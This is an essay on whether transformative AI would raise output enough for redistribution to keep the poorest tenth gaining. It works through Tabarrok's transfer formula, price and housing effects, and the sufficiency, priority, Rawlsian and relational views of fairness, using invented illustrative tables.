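# Would transformative AI bring abundance, and could redistribution keep the poorest gaining?

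## The claim that AI would bring abundance

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all economically valuable work, or that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Some economists and several heads of AI companies expect it to make economies far larger than they would otherwise be. Many of them also think a government could then spend a modest part of the gain on social programmes and keep making even its poorest citizens better off each year. People usually call this prospect "abundance", though they use the word for several different things.

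The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI greatly raises what the economy produces.
2. Governments can tax some of the gain.
3. Governments use the money to keep their social programmes going, or to enlarge them.
4. Therefore the poorest people consume more each year.

"The poorest" here means the tenth of a country's people with the lowest consumption after taxes and benefits. Consumption means the goods and services a household uses, including public services, adjusted for prices.

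The conclusion does not quite follow, because all three premises could be true while AI cut a poor family's wages, or raised its rent, by more than the social programmes added. The conclusion therefore also depends on an assumption about wages and prices, which needs as much checking as the assumptions about growth and taxes.

### The economic terms

A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services it produces in a year. Nearly all of that value becomes somebody's income. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of companies, machines, buildings and land. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, starts its tax model from a US labour share of 57 percent. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel,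 puts the historical capital share in the developed world at between 20 and 40 percent.

A transfer is money or a service that the state gives people without buying anything from them, such as a pension or a free school place. Most social programmes consist of transfers.

The no-AI path is the course that output or incomes would have taken without further AI. Nobody can observe it, so economists have to assume one. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a September 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the George Mason University economist Alex Tabarrok assumes growth of 2 percent a year in output per person and a labour share of 60 percent. He starts from the fact that workers' total income equals GDP times the labour share. If an economy produces 100 and the labour share is 60 percent, workers receive 60. Suppose AI doubles output over ten years while the labour share drops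 to 40 percent. Workers then receive 80. On the no-AI path, output would have reached about 122 and workers would have received 73. Workers as a group are therefore better off with AI in this example, even though the labour share has fallen by a third.

Tabarrok's claim is about workers as a group. He warns that particular occupations could lose heavily, and many of the poorest have little paid work to begin with.

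### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

Tabarrok's post is the clearest statement of the optimistic case. He calculates that, if growth is fast enough, a transfer of about 5 percent of GDP would keep workers as a whole on the income path they would have had without AI, even after AI had displaced three-quarters of their income. The University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek took a similar view two years earlier in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). He argues that firms in an industrial economy can keep adding machines but not people, so labour is the bottleneck and its scarcity has held wages up. Once machines can do everything that workers do, firms can multiply every input they need, which makes output grow faster and lowers the market value of human work. Korinek proposes giving a "small sliver" of the rising output to the workers whose labour has lost value.

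Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called AI and robotics "the path to abundance for all" at Davos in January 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*). In April he proposed that the federal government send out cheques for a "universal HIGH INCOME", in a post that Reason reprinted in *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named "universal prosperity" as one of the company's aims in *Our principles* (2026).

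Most of these people hold something weaker than the slogan. They mostly claim that growth would make it affordable to keep the poorest gaining, and they offer hopes and proposals on whether governments would do it. Amodei warns in the same essay that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". Altman adds that governments may need new economic models if everyone is to share in the gains, and Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, write that the future they want "will not happen automatically". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports that Altman told an investors' conference in March 2026 that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital and that AI is upsetting it. Altman added, "I don't think anyone knows what to do".

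Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, doubts that AI will bring huge economic gains soon. In a June 2026 interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he estimated that firms will profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term, which would add 1 or 1.5 percent to GDP. He said huge gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task, and he was sceptical that it is near. These doubts are about whether transformative AI is coming soon, and they leave open how the poorest would fare if it came. *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026) argues that digital technology widened inequality over the past 40 years and that AI need not do the same, provided developers redirect it from excessive automation towards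 helping workers.

Economists' views on growth are generally closer to Acemoglu's than to Amodei's. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, in which economists expected US GDP to stay close to its historical trend up to 2030 and gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. Asked to assume such progress, they still forecast annual growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050, against 2.4 percent in 2025, with the richest tenth of Americans holding 80 percent of the wealth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes those figures and the finding that disagreement about AI's capabilities accounts for only about 5 percent of the variance in the forecasts, so economists who agree on what AI will be able to do can still disagree widely about its economic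 effects.

A working paper from the Anthropic Institute, the research arm of the AI company Anthropic, includes much higher growth figures (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026). In its "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. In its "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Because the scenarios differ so widely, rapid growth is a supposition, and it makes sense to ask what would follow for the poorest if it happened.

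Trammell and Patel are willing to suppose that AI would bring abundance, but they question who would own it. They argue that once machines can fully replace workers, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Because the richest save the most and earn the best returns, in their view, the richest and their heirs would end up owning almost everything without strong redistribution. Strictly, this is an argument about inequality, because the poorest could still gain every year in an extremely unequal country if taxes and transfers were large enough.

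Others doubt that the gains from AI would be shared. The economist Ioana Marinescu, of the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that the people who profit from AI may ask afterwards why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Hertz (2026) writes in a January newspaper column that, historically, once wealth is concentrated, its owners "seldom volunteer to share it".

### Three meanings of abundance

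Musk's version of the claim slides between ideas that need separating. As Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* summarises it, robots and AI will make vastly more goods, which will bring costs down, which will let everyone afford the good life. Each "which" carries the reader from one meaning of abundance to another:

- More total output: GDP is much higher than on the no-AI path.
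- Lower prices for what people need: a given income buys more housing, food, energy and care.
- Secure access for everyone: each person can count on getting the necessities, whatever happens to their job or their savings.

More output need not make necessities cheaper, because GDP can double while the output of necessities stays the same. Imagine a country that produces 50 units of housing, food and energy and 50 units of everything else. AI raises "everything else" to 150. GDP has doubled, but the country produces no more housing, food or energy than before. If the newly rich then bid for the same land, rents go up.

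Korinek disputes the Silicon Valley expectation that all prices will collapse, arguing that the price of one thing relative to another is what matters. When robots become cheaper relative to flats, a flat is worth more robots than before. He thinks computers, robots and human labour may lose value relative to housing, energy and food, which depend on land and other resources whose supply is hard to increase. The law can also keep prices high when production costs are low, as with Korinek's example of a patented medicine that costs almost nothing to make but that many patients cannot afford.

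Fortune (2026) reported that Musk told *The Economist* in July that by 2036 goods and services will be so plentiful that money becomes irrelevant. But money will still matter as long as some things people want have a price above zero, because in a market economy who gets them depends largely on who can pay. Altman's hope of making AI "too cheap to meter" is more plausible, but it concerns the price of only one product, and a family with unlimited free tutoring and legal advice could still fall behind on the rent.

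GDP could also fall while abundance grows. Altman has suggested that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", where prices keep falling. That could happen to GDP in current dollars, but GDP adjusted for price changes should still rise if people are getting more goods. Statisticians struggle, however, to count things that people get for free.

Low prices also do not guarantee access, since someone with no income cannot buy bread even at half price. Marinescu notes that unemployment insurance in the United States depends on a record of past work, so it may fail the long-term jobless and young people who never got a first job, who are among those AI might hit hardest. The gap is much larger worldwide. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 52 percent of people have any social protection. Demis Hassabis, who heads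 Google DeepMind, seems to have this in mind when he says that "radical abundance" works only if it is "distributed fairly". Quartz quotes him calling fair distribution "more of a political question".

### What decides a household's consumption

To find out which kind of abundance would reach a poor family, it helps to write down where its consumption comes from:

> consumption = (wages + capital income + transfers − taxes − saving) ÷ prices

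This is an identity, so it holds for every household in every year. Capital income covers interest, dividends, rent and profits. Free public services count as transfers, valued at what they cost to provide. Saving is negative for a household that borrows. "Prices" is a price index for what this household buys, set to 1 in the starting year. GDP is not in the formula, so growth can affect a household only by changing one of the six terms on the right.

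The capital income of the poorest will not change much. According to Trammell, about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about 42 percent held no shares as of 2022. People with little wealth are not always the people who consume least (a newly qualified doctor with student loans is an exception), but the two groups overlap heavily. If a household has $1,000 in shares that pay 4 percent a year and AI doubles the payout, the household gains $40 a year. Poor households also save little, and their income taxes depend mostly on their wages. Whether the poorest gain will therefore depend mainly on wages, transfers and prices.

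Wages could rise or fall. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), pay rises faster than GDP for workers who are essential to building AI and falls for workers whom AI replaces. The effect on households also depends on how the loss of work is spread. In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Tabarrok points out that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week involve the same total hours. But if hourly pay stays the same, a household that depends on one job would lose two-fifths of its wages under a three-day week, and all of them if that job disappeared.

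An invented household in a rich country illustrates the identity. It earns $20,000 a year in wages, receives $12,000 in transfers, pays $2,000 in tax and saves nothing, so it consumes $30,000. It spends half of that on housing, food and energy. Over ten years, AI doubles the country's GDP and halves the household's wages. Prices rise 20 percent for housing, food and energy and fall 20 percent for everything else the household buys, so its price index stays at 1. The table shows three possible outcomes.

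| | Today | Benefits rise only with prices | Benefits double with GDP | Benefits double, but housing, food and energy rise 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Capital income | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Transfers | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Taxes | −$2,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Saving | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Price index | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
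| Consumption | $30,000 | $21,000 | $33,000 | $27,500 |

GDP is twice as high in every column after the first. The household ends up 30 percent poorer if benefits rise only with prices, and 10 percent better off if they double along with GDP. But if rent, food and fuel rise by 60 percent instead of 20, it ends up worse off even with doubled benefits.

The household's consumption of $33,000 is 10 percent higher than it was, which seems to support the optimists. But it is 10 percent lower than the roughly $36,600 the household would have been consuming by then without AI, if growth had been 2 percent a year and shared evenly.

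## What it means for the poorest to gain

That household gained or lost depending on the comparison. A promise that the poorest will "keep rising" also depends on a comparison, often an unstated one, and on who counts as the poorest. Changing either can turn a success into a failure on the same figures.

### Compared with what?

The simplest test is to compare how well off the poorest are in the future with how well off they are today. Statisticians can measure both, which is a major advantage, but the test is easy to pass because ordinary growth may be enough even without AI.

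Judging whether AI helped requires a comparison with the no-AI path, and the result can depend on the growth rate assumed for that path. At 2 percent a year, the household's $33,000 is less than it would have had without AI. At 1 percent, it would have had $33,100 without AI, so AI makes almost no difference. At half a percent, AI leaves it about $1,500 ahead. National growth is not a reliable guide to the right rate, because the poorest may get more or less than the average share of it.

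Even the no-AI path may seem too low a bar, because if AI doubles what a country produces and a household ends up where it would have been without AI, it has received none of the gain. Some people would therefore compare the household's consumption with a fair share, but "fair" can mean very different amounts. Suppose AI doubles the average household's consumption from $60,000 to $120,000. A household that started at $30,000 should reach $60,000 if fairness means growing at the same rate as the average, $90,000 if it means every household gets the same number of extra dollars, and $120,000 if it means all households end up equal.

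In *When Does Equality Matter?*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon sets out an argument for starting from equal shares. Partners who have put the same time and money into a firm have equal claims on its profits. If a society is a cooperative scheme for mutual benefit, its members have, at least at first sight, equal claims on what they produce together. Scanlon finds this appealing but calls it "quite radical", and he admits that it is controversial to assume that all members of a society have invested equally. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected that the argument leaves out the claims of people who discovered or made the valuable things, and the founders of AI companies could raise the same objection.

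Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, examines how far luck weakens such claims. People who find manna on their land have done nothing to earn it. Perhaps the same is true of those who work no harder than others but have better soil, and of those born with more valuable talents. Parfit points out that accepting all this only removes an objection to redistribution. Showing that the money should go towards equality takes another argument, since a utilitarian would spend it wherever it did the most good. Economists therefore cannot calculate a fair share until someone settles the ethical question.

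### The same people or the same rung?

The poorest tenth can be different people each year. In a hypothetical country of ten people, AI cuts the pay of office workers (F to I) and raises the pay of manual workers (A to E), while J owns the AI. The figures are consumption in thousands of dollars.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 56 | 70 | 90 |
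| After | 25 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 200 |

A chart of the poorest tenth would show a gain of 20 percent, from $10,000 to $12,000. But the poorest person is now F, who has just lost 70 percent. A, who used to be the poorest, has gained 150 percent. The chart would not show that four of the ten people have lost more than two-thirds of their consumption.

A country's poorest tenth can also consume less than the previous year's poorest tenth without anyone becoming poorer. This can happen when a rich country admits migrants who triple their incomes by moving but are still poorer than everyone who already lived there, because the migrants then count among the poorest tenth.

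Following the bottom rung shows how bad the worst position in the country is. Following particular people shows whom a change has hurt, but it requires surveys that return to the same households year after year.

Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off now from people who are worse off over their whole lives, and notes that the political philosopher John Rawls and many others judge by whole lives. A may then have a stronger claim to help than F, even though F is now much poorer, because A has spent twenty years on $10,000 a year while F spent them on $40,000. F would have the stronger claim if we judged by annual statistics on the poorest tenth, because those only measure current income.

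### What four ethical views require

Harry Frankfurt argues in *On Inequality* (2015) that what matters morally about money is that each person has enough. If everyone did, it would be of no "special or deliberate concern" that some had more. His 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, which made this "doctrine of sufficiency" well known, had denied that the difference would matter morally at all. If Frankfurt is right, the poorest need not keep gaining every year once everyone has enough. But it is hard to say how much is enough, and a small change in the threshold can reverse the conclusion.

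Parfit's priority view is that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are," with no threshold. The priority a person gets depends on their own level, whatever anyone else has. In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A large enough benefit to the better off can still outweigh a small one to the worse off, but Parfit gives no formula for how large it must be and leaves that to judgement.

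Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Parfit reads it as an extreme version of the priority view, one that gives the worst-off group absolute priority. He adds that Rawls meant it for a society's basic institutions, and only alongside equal liberty and fair opportunity. He also says it concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, so it is about the worst-off position, whoever occupies it.

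The difference principle is much more demanding than a requirement that the poorest keep gaining, because it compares what they get with the most they could have got. Suppose AI doubles GDP and the poorest gain every year, for a total of 10 percent. If they would have gained 50 percent under other institutions, the result still violates the principle.

Suppose AI enriched its owners and left the poorest exactly where they were, and nobody could transfer the gain. Parfit finds three incompatible answers in Rawls's book: that this would be worse than equality, just as good, and better. He thinks Rawls's main argument supports "better", since people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society would not give up a possible gain merely to hold others back.

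Relational egalitarians care about how people stand towards one another. They object to societies in which some people can look down on others, order them about or shut them out, and they care about money mainly because it can lead to such treatment. Jonathan Wolff notes in his review of Scanlon's 2018 book, *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, that Scanlon calls his position "relational" and "pluralistic". On one version of relational egalitarianism, everyone must have enough to take part in society as an equal. Beyond that, differences in income are acceptable to the extent that the rich cannot turn them into rank or political influence.

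A relational egalitarian therefore learns little from a single statistic of inequality. Scanlon imagines two societies in which 99 percent of people have the same tolerable income. The remaining 1 percent are much richer in one society and much poorer in the other. Hardly anyone would find the two equally troubling, yet both may have the same Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality, which runs from 0 to 1. If 99 people have incomes of $40,000 each, the coefficient is 0.01 whether the hundredth has no income or about $81,000.

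### Levelling down

Some egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose a solar storm destroys the data centres and most of the AI owners' wealth, in a country where the poorest got nothing from AI and so lose nothing. Inequality falls, so these egalitarians must count the storm as an improvement in one respect, although nobody is better off. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection.

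Egalitarians can reply that the storm was still a disaster overall, because equality is only one of the things they value. Parfit (2012) rejects this reply, arguing that a moral theory should be right about which facts can make an outcome better, as well as in its overall verdicts.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down can make an outcome better in one respect. He argues that the objection seems powerful because people assume that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. Against this assumption, he describes two worlds in which the saints fare equally well. In the first, the sinners fare badly, and in the second, they fare better than the saints. The second world is worse for nobody, yet it seems worse to many people. If they are right, an outcome can be worse without being worse for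 anyone, and inequality might be one reason. Temkin thinks a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is. He still would not blind anybody, because equality "is not all that matters".

Temkin's argument succeeds as a defence against the levelling-down objection, which Parfit himself thought had great force but was not decisive. But it does little to persuade someone who isn't already convinced that inequality is bad even when it has no effects. Temkin's example of the saints and sinners will not move a person who does not believe that sinners deserve to suffer.

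Scanlon's answer matters more in practice because most inequalities have effects. If a wide gap humiliates the poor or gives the rich power over them, there is good reason to narrow it even if the poor get no more money, and the levelling-down objection does not apply to that reason.

### Whether inequality still matters if the poorest gain

Even if the poorest gain every year, the wealth of others, including the owners of AI, can harm them in ways that their own consumption does not show. Where the gap has no bad effects, Frankfurt and Parfit would largely agree that it is unimportant how rich the owners become. On their views, the rich matter mainly as a source of money for redistribution.

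One way is through positional goods, the economist Fred Hirsch's term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for goods whose value to a person depends on what others have, such as a place at a leading university. Suppose a university admits the 100 applicants with the best exam marks, and last year the lowest successful mark was 68. A free AI tutor raises a poor applicant's mark from 70 to 75, but richer families buy much better tutors and the lowest successful mark rises to 80. The applicant has consumed more education and learned more than before, but no longer gets in. The economist Robert Frank has argued that spending at the top also pushes up what people lower down feel they have to spend, as each group tries to keep up with the one just above it.

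Much of what the poorest lack is not positional, however. Insulin and a warm bedroom do people as much good when their neighbours are rich. Equality would also change who gets the places at the top without creating more of them, and a government can do some of that directly, for example by paying for the same tutoring for everyone or by drawing lots among qualified applicants. This reply is weaker for goods that people need to be respectable. Scanlon cites Adam Smith's remark that some people are so much poorer than others that they cannot go out in public without shame. As everyone else's income rises, people need more to avoid that shame, so a fixed basket of goods may stop being enough.

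The objection about unequal power is harder to answer. Scanlon argues that if a few people own almost everything, they can decide where others work, what they can buy and, if they own the media, how they understand their own society. He distinguishes the complaint that the poor have fewer good options from the complaint that they live under somebody else's control, which can be objectionable even if the powerful never interfere. A generous allowance might give the poor better options, but it would not free them from that control, and may increase it if the people who pay can stop paying.

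The usual reply is that governments can keep money out of politics, break up monopolies and limit who owns the media while leaving large fortunes alone. Whether they would manage this against the owners of advanced AI is a political question, and the answer also affects whether redistribution would last. So even someone who cares only about the poorest people's consumption has reason to worry about how much power those owners hold.

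The third worry is that benefits might replace a job's pay but not the recognised place it gives people among those who keep society going. A household that receives as much in benefits as it lost in wages can consume just as much as before, but may still feel that others look down on it. But pensioners and students seldom lose respect for not doing paid work. Scanlon's account of status offers a possible explanation, which is that income gaps humiliate people only in combination with prevailing attitudes about what makes someone socially acceptable, and attitudes can change. If almost nobody worked, being out of work would not set anyone apart. The danger is probably greatest when AI has taken only some jobs, say one in ten, and the people still working regard a job as proof of worth.

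### Three outcomes for five people

An invented society of five people helps show where the views differ. The figures are again consumption in thousands of dollars, and the later columns are ten years after "today". On the no-AI path, everyone's consumption grows 2 percent a year.

| | Today | No-AI path | Unshared boom | Boom with a floor | Slower, shared growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 24 | 12 | 23 | 40 |
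| Ben | 30 | 37 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Cal | 40 | 49 | 45 | 90 | 62 |
| Dee | 50 | 61 | 73 | 127 | 84 |
| Eve | 60 | 73 | 450 | 300 | 164 |
| Total | 200 | 244 | 600 | 600 | 400 |

Suppose "enough" is $22,000. The priority view needs some weights, so the table below tries two. With gentle weights, the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to a person's consumption, so that at today's levels a dollar for Ann counts three times as much as a dollar for Eve. With steep weights it falls with the square of consumption, and Ann's dollar counts nine times as much. (These weights combine two things that Parfit keeps apart: money does less good to richer people, and the good it does them matters less.)

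| View | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Floor and shared growth tie | – | Unshared boom |
| Priority, gentle weights | Boom with a floor | Shared growth | Unshared boom |
| Priority, steep weights | Shared growth | Boom with a floor | Unshared boom |
| Difference principle | Shared growth | Boom with a floor | Unshared boom |
| Relational equality | Probably shared growth | Probably boom with a floor | Unshared boom |

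All of them rank the unshared boom last, although it produces three times as much as today's economy. They disagree about the other two outcomes. Frankfurt would consider them equally good, since everyone has enough in both, but if "enough" were $25,000 he would have to prefer shared growth. The difference principle favours shared growth because Ann gets $17,000 more, even though the other four, including Ben, the second-poorest, get $217,000 less in total. Critics of Rawls think that is too much for the others to give up.

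The relational ranking is only probable because it depends on facts not in the table. Eve consumes 13 times as much as Ann in the boom with a floor and about 4 times as much under shared growth. If Eve could not use the difference to buy influence or better schooling for her children, a relational egalitarian might accept the boom. Someone who cared only about equality would prefer today's incomes to all three outcomes, even though shared growth makes all five people better off.

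Much of the disagreement disappears if a transfer is possible. If $20,000 went from Eve to Ann in the boom with a floor, Ann would have $43,000, and all five people would have more than under shared growth. This outcome would rank first under the difference principle, and first or tied for first under sufficiency and both versions of the priority view. The transfer is less than 7 percent of Eve's consumption and about 3 percent of what the society produces. Tabarrok and others who think a modest share would be enough make this kind of claim about real economies. The claim fails if taxing people like Eve shrinks the total too much, or if they can block the tax.

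### The measure

From here on, "the poorest gain" means that the real consumption of the poorest tenth rises. This measure tracks the bottom tenth, whoever is in it, so people who fall into it from higher up need separate mention. It suits sufficiency, priority and the difference principle, which all concern how much the poorest actually have. The report gives the change in consumption as two percentages, one relative to today and one relative to the path without AI. It reports relative position separately, as the poorest tenth's consumption as a share of the median person's, because relative position matters for status and positional goods.

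With only five people, Ann has to stand in for the poorest tenth:

| | Against today | Against the no-AI path | Share of Cal's consumption (today 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared boom | −40% | −51% | 27% |
| Boom with a floor | +15% | −6% | 26% |
| Slower, shared growth | +100% | +64% | 65% |

If Ann lived entirely on a benefit that rose only with prices, the first figure would stay at zero while ordinary growth pushed the other two down.

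## Whether faster growth could pay for redistribution

Fast growth can make up for a fall in the labour share, and simple algebra shows how much growth is needed. Tabarrok's claim that a modest fraction of GDP would be enough depends on this algebra.

### The transfer formula

Let Y be GDP without AI in some future year, say ten years from now, and let s₀ be the labour share in that case. With AI, GDP that year is R times as large and the labour share is s₁.

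Workers would have earned s₀ × Y without AI, and they earn s₁ × R × Y with it. The shortfall is s₀Y − s₁RY. The government has to find the money in the economy that actually exists, whose GDP is RY, so the last step is to divide the shortfall by RY:

> transfer as a share of GDP = s₀/R − s₁

The term s₀/R is the break-even labour share, at which workers earn exactly what they would have earned without AI. If the actual labour share is higher, workers as a group earn more and need no transfer.

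In his Marginal Revolution post, Tabarrok looks ten years ahead and assumes that without AI, output per person grows 2 percent a year and the labour share is 60 percent. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, output per person reaches 1.63 times today's level instead of 1.22 times. The ratio of the two, R, is then 1.34, and workers break even at a labour share of about 45 percent. At 10 percent growth, R is 2.13 and the labour share can fall to about 28 percent before workers earn less than they would without AI.

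He applies the calculation to three views of the future. His "econ-pessimist" follows Acemoglu and expects AI to displace little work and add little growth. The "econ-optimist", Tabarrok's own position, thinks automation will also create new tasks for people. The "techno-optimist" follows Amodei and expects AI to displace three-quarters of labour income and growth to reach 10 percent. The last two rows of the table, added here, keep the techno-optimist's labour share but remove some or all of the extra growth.

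| | Growth per year | R | Break-even share | Labour share | Transfer, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econ-pessimist | 2.1% | 1.01 | 59.4% | 56.6% | 2.7 |
| Econ-optimist | 4.1% | 1.23 | 48.9% | 51.4% | none |
| Techno-optimist | 10% | 2.13 | 28.2% | 22.9% | 5.3 |
| Same labour share, less growth | 5% | 1.34 | 44.9% | 22.9% | 22.0 |
| Same labour share, ordinary growth | 2% | 1.00 | 60.0% | 22.9% | 37.1 |

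(Tabarrok's growth rates are rounded, which is why the first row is a tenth of a point out.)

The bottom row shows the bad case, a transfer of 37 percent of GDP. That is about six times what federal payroll taxes raise today, which Tabarrok puts at 6 percent of GDP. He concedes that redistribution would be "very difficult" if AI sharply reduced the labour share without speeding up growth. If the labour share fell to 22.9 percent, workers would need no transfer only if the economy grew about 12 percent a year for the whole decade.

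The calculation also covers only year ten, and earlier years could be harder. Suppose the labour share has already fallen to 41 percent by year five, but growth has averaged only 3 percent because firms are still reorganising. The transfer needed that year would be 16 percent of GDP. A boom in years six to ten would eventually solve the problem, but people who lost their income in year three would need support before then.

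Tabarrok adds that a transfer of 5 percent of GDP need not raise taxes by 5 percent of GDP, because the government could cut payroll taxes and tax consumption instead. This would work less well than he suggests in the case he is discussing, because payroll tax revenue falls as labour's share of GDP falls. If payroll taxes raise 6 percent of GDP when the labour share is 60 percent, the same rates would raise about 2.3 percent when it is 22.9 percent. Abolishing them would then give workers less than half of the 5.3 percent of GDP they need.

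### What the sum leaves out

The formula protects workers only as a group. In the econ-optimist's case, workers earn 63 units against 60 on the no-AI path, so the formula gives a transfer of zero. Suppose the worst-paid third would have earned 12 of those 60 units, and AI halves their pay to 6 while the other workers' total pay rises to 57. Restoring the worst-paid third's pay to 12 would take 6 units, or about 5 percent of a GDP of 123.

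In Jackson and Kanik's model, making everyone better off therefore requires transfers from the workers who gain to the workers AI replaces. To keep the ratio between the two groups' after-tax pay constant, the government has to tax a growing share of the winners' wages as AI spreads.

The formula can also overstate the problem for the very poorest. If the poorest tenth would have consumed 3 percent of GDP without AI, and AI wiped out all of that consumption, replacing it would cost the government 3 percent of GDP with ordinary growth and 1.4 percent with 10 percent growth. But the cost depends heavily on how many people need support, and displaced workers would join the poorest tenth at the bottom. If 40 percent of the population had no other income and needed the same support per person, the cost would be 12 percent of GDP with ordinary growth and 5.6 percent with 10 percent growth.

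The choice of goal matters even more. The formula aims to give workers the income they would have had without AI, so they get none of the gain from it. In the techno-optimist's case, workers end up with 60 units after the transfer, while the owners of capital have 153 instead of 40. If workers were instead to keep 60 percent of the larger GDP, the transfer would be s₀ − s₁. That doesn't depend on R, so it is 37 percent of GDP however fast the economy grows. Raising workers to 1.5 times their no-AI income would take about 19 percent. Tabarrok's 5 percent therefore only keeps workers from losing, and giving them a share of the gain at either of these levels would take several times as much.

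He also assumes that the government can tax the gain without shrinking it. If the tax instead discouraged enough investment to lower growth from 10 percent to 9, the transfer would rise from 5.3 to 8 percent of GDP.

### Output that nobody consumes yet

GDP includes investment. A new data centre adds to GDP in the year a company builds it, but it does not feed or house anybody that year, and a government cannot hand it out. Suppose that without AI a country produces 100 units, invests 20 and consumes 80. With AI it produces 213 but invests half of that in data centres, chips and power plants. Consumption rises by only a third, to about 106, although GDP more than doubles.

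The United States is in a smaller investment boom of this kind. According to the first official estimate, GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with business investment growing at 12.7 percent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Consumer spending grew at 3.8 percent, so households on average were not yet cutting back. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, reported that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in September.

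Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent. Rainey writes that data centres squeezed out home building, whereas Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates and notes that housing investment had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters. If Rainey is right, the boom is already making housing, which poor households need, scarcer. Much of the data-centre equipment also comes from abroad. Statisticians add a company's purchase of foreign chips to investment and subtract it as an import, so the purchase itself does not change GDP.

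Investment is supposed to raise consumption later, and AI companies' spending suggests that they expect it to. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a paper by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter that uses this spending to estimate the productivity gains the companies expect. The five largest cloud companies invested roughly $380 billion in 2025, and the paper projects $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. If the companies are building until one more data centre would earn no profit, they must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by about 170 percent. That would make US GDP between 5 and 58 percent higher by 2030.

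In the transfer formula, the break-even share is 57 percent if GDP is 5 percent higher and 38 percent if GDP is 58 percent higher. The 5 percent estimate deserves more weight, because the higher estimates require further productivity booms in 2029 and 2030. All the estimates measure what the companies believe. If companies are wrong, or overbuild to keep rivals out, they will raise GDP for a few years without adding much to anybody's consumption.

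### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is the broadest evidence on how fast specialists think the economy would grow. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of very accurate forecasting ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. In its "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory, all at no greater cost than human labor. Respondents had to allow for possible delays in the use of these systems because of regulation or habit.

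| | Median forecast of yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049, rapid scenario | Range from 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

None of the medians comes near Tabarrok's 10 percent. On the economists' figures, the US economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger in the rapid scenario than on the path they actually expect. The break-even share would then be about 48 percent, so the labour share could fall by only 12 points over a quarter of a century before workers as a group lost out. (The path they expect already includes some AI, so the true no-AI path is probably lower and the room for a fall somewhat greater.)

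The economists noted that electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity, and that power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build. An ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration may also offset some of the gain from AI. Several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

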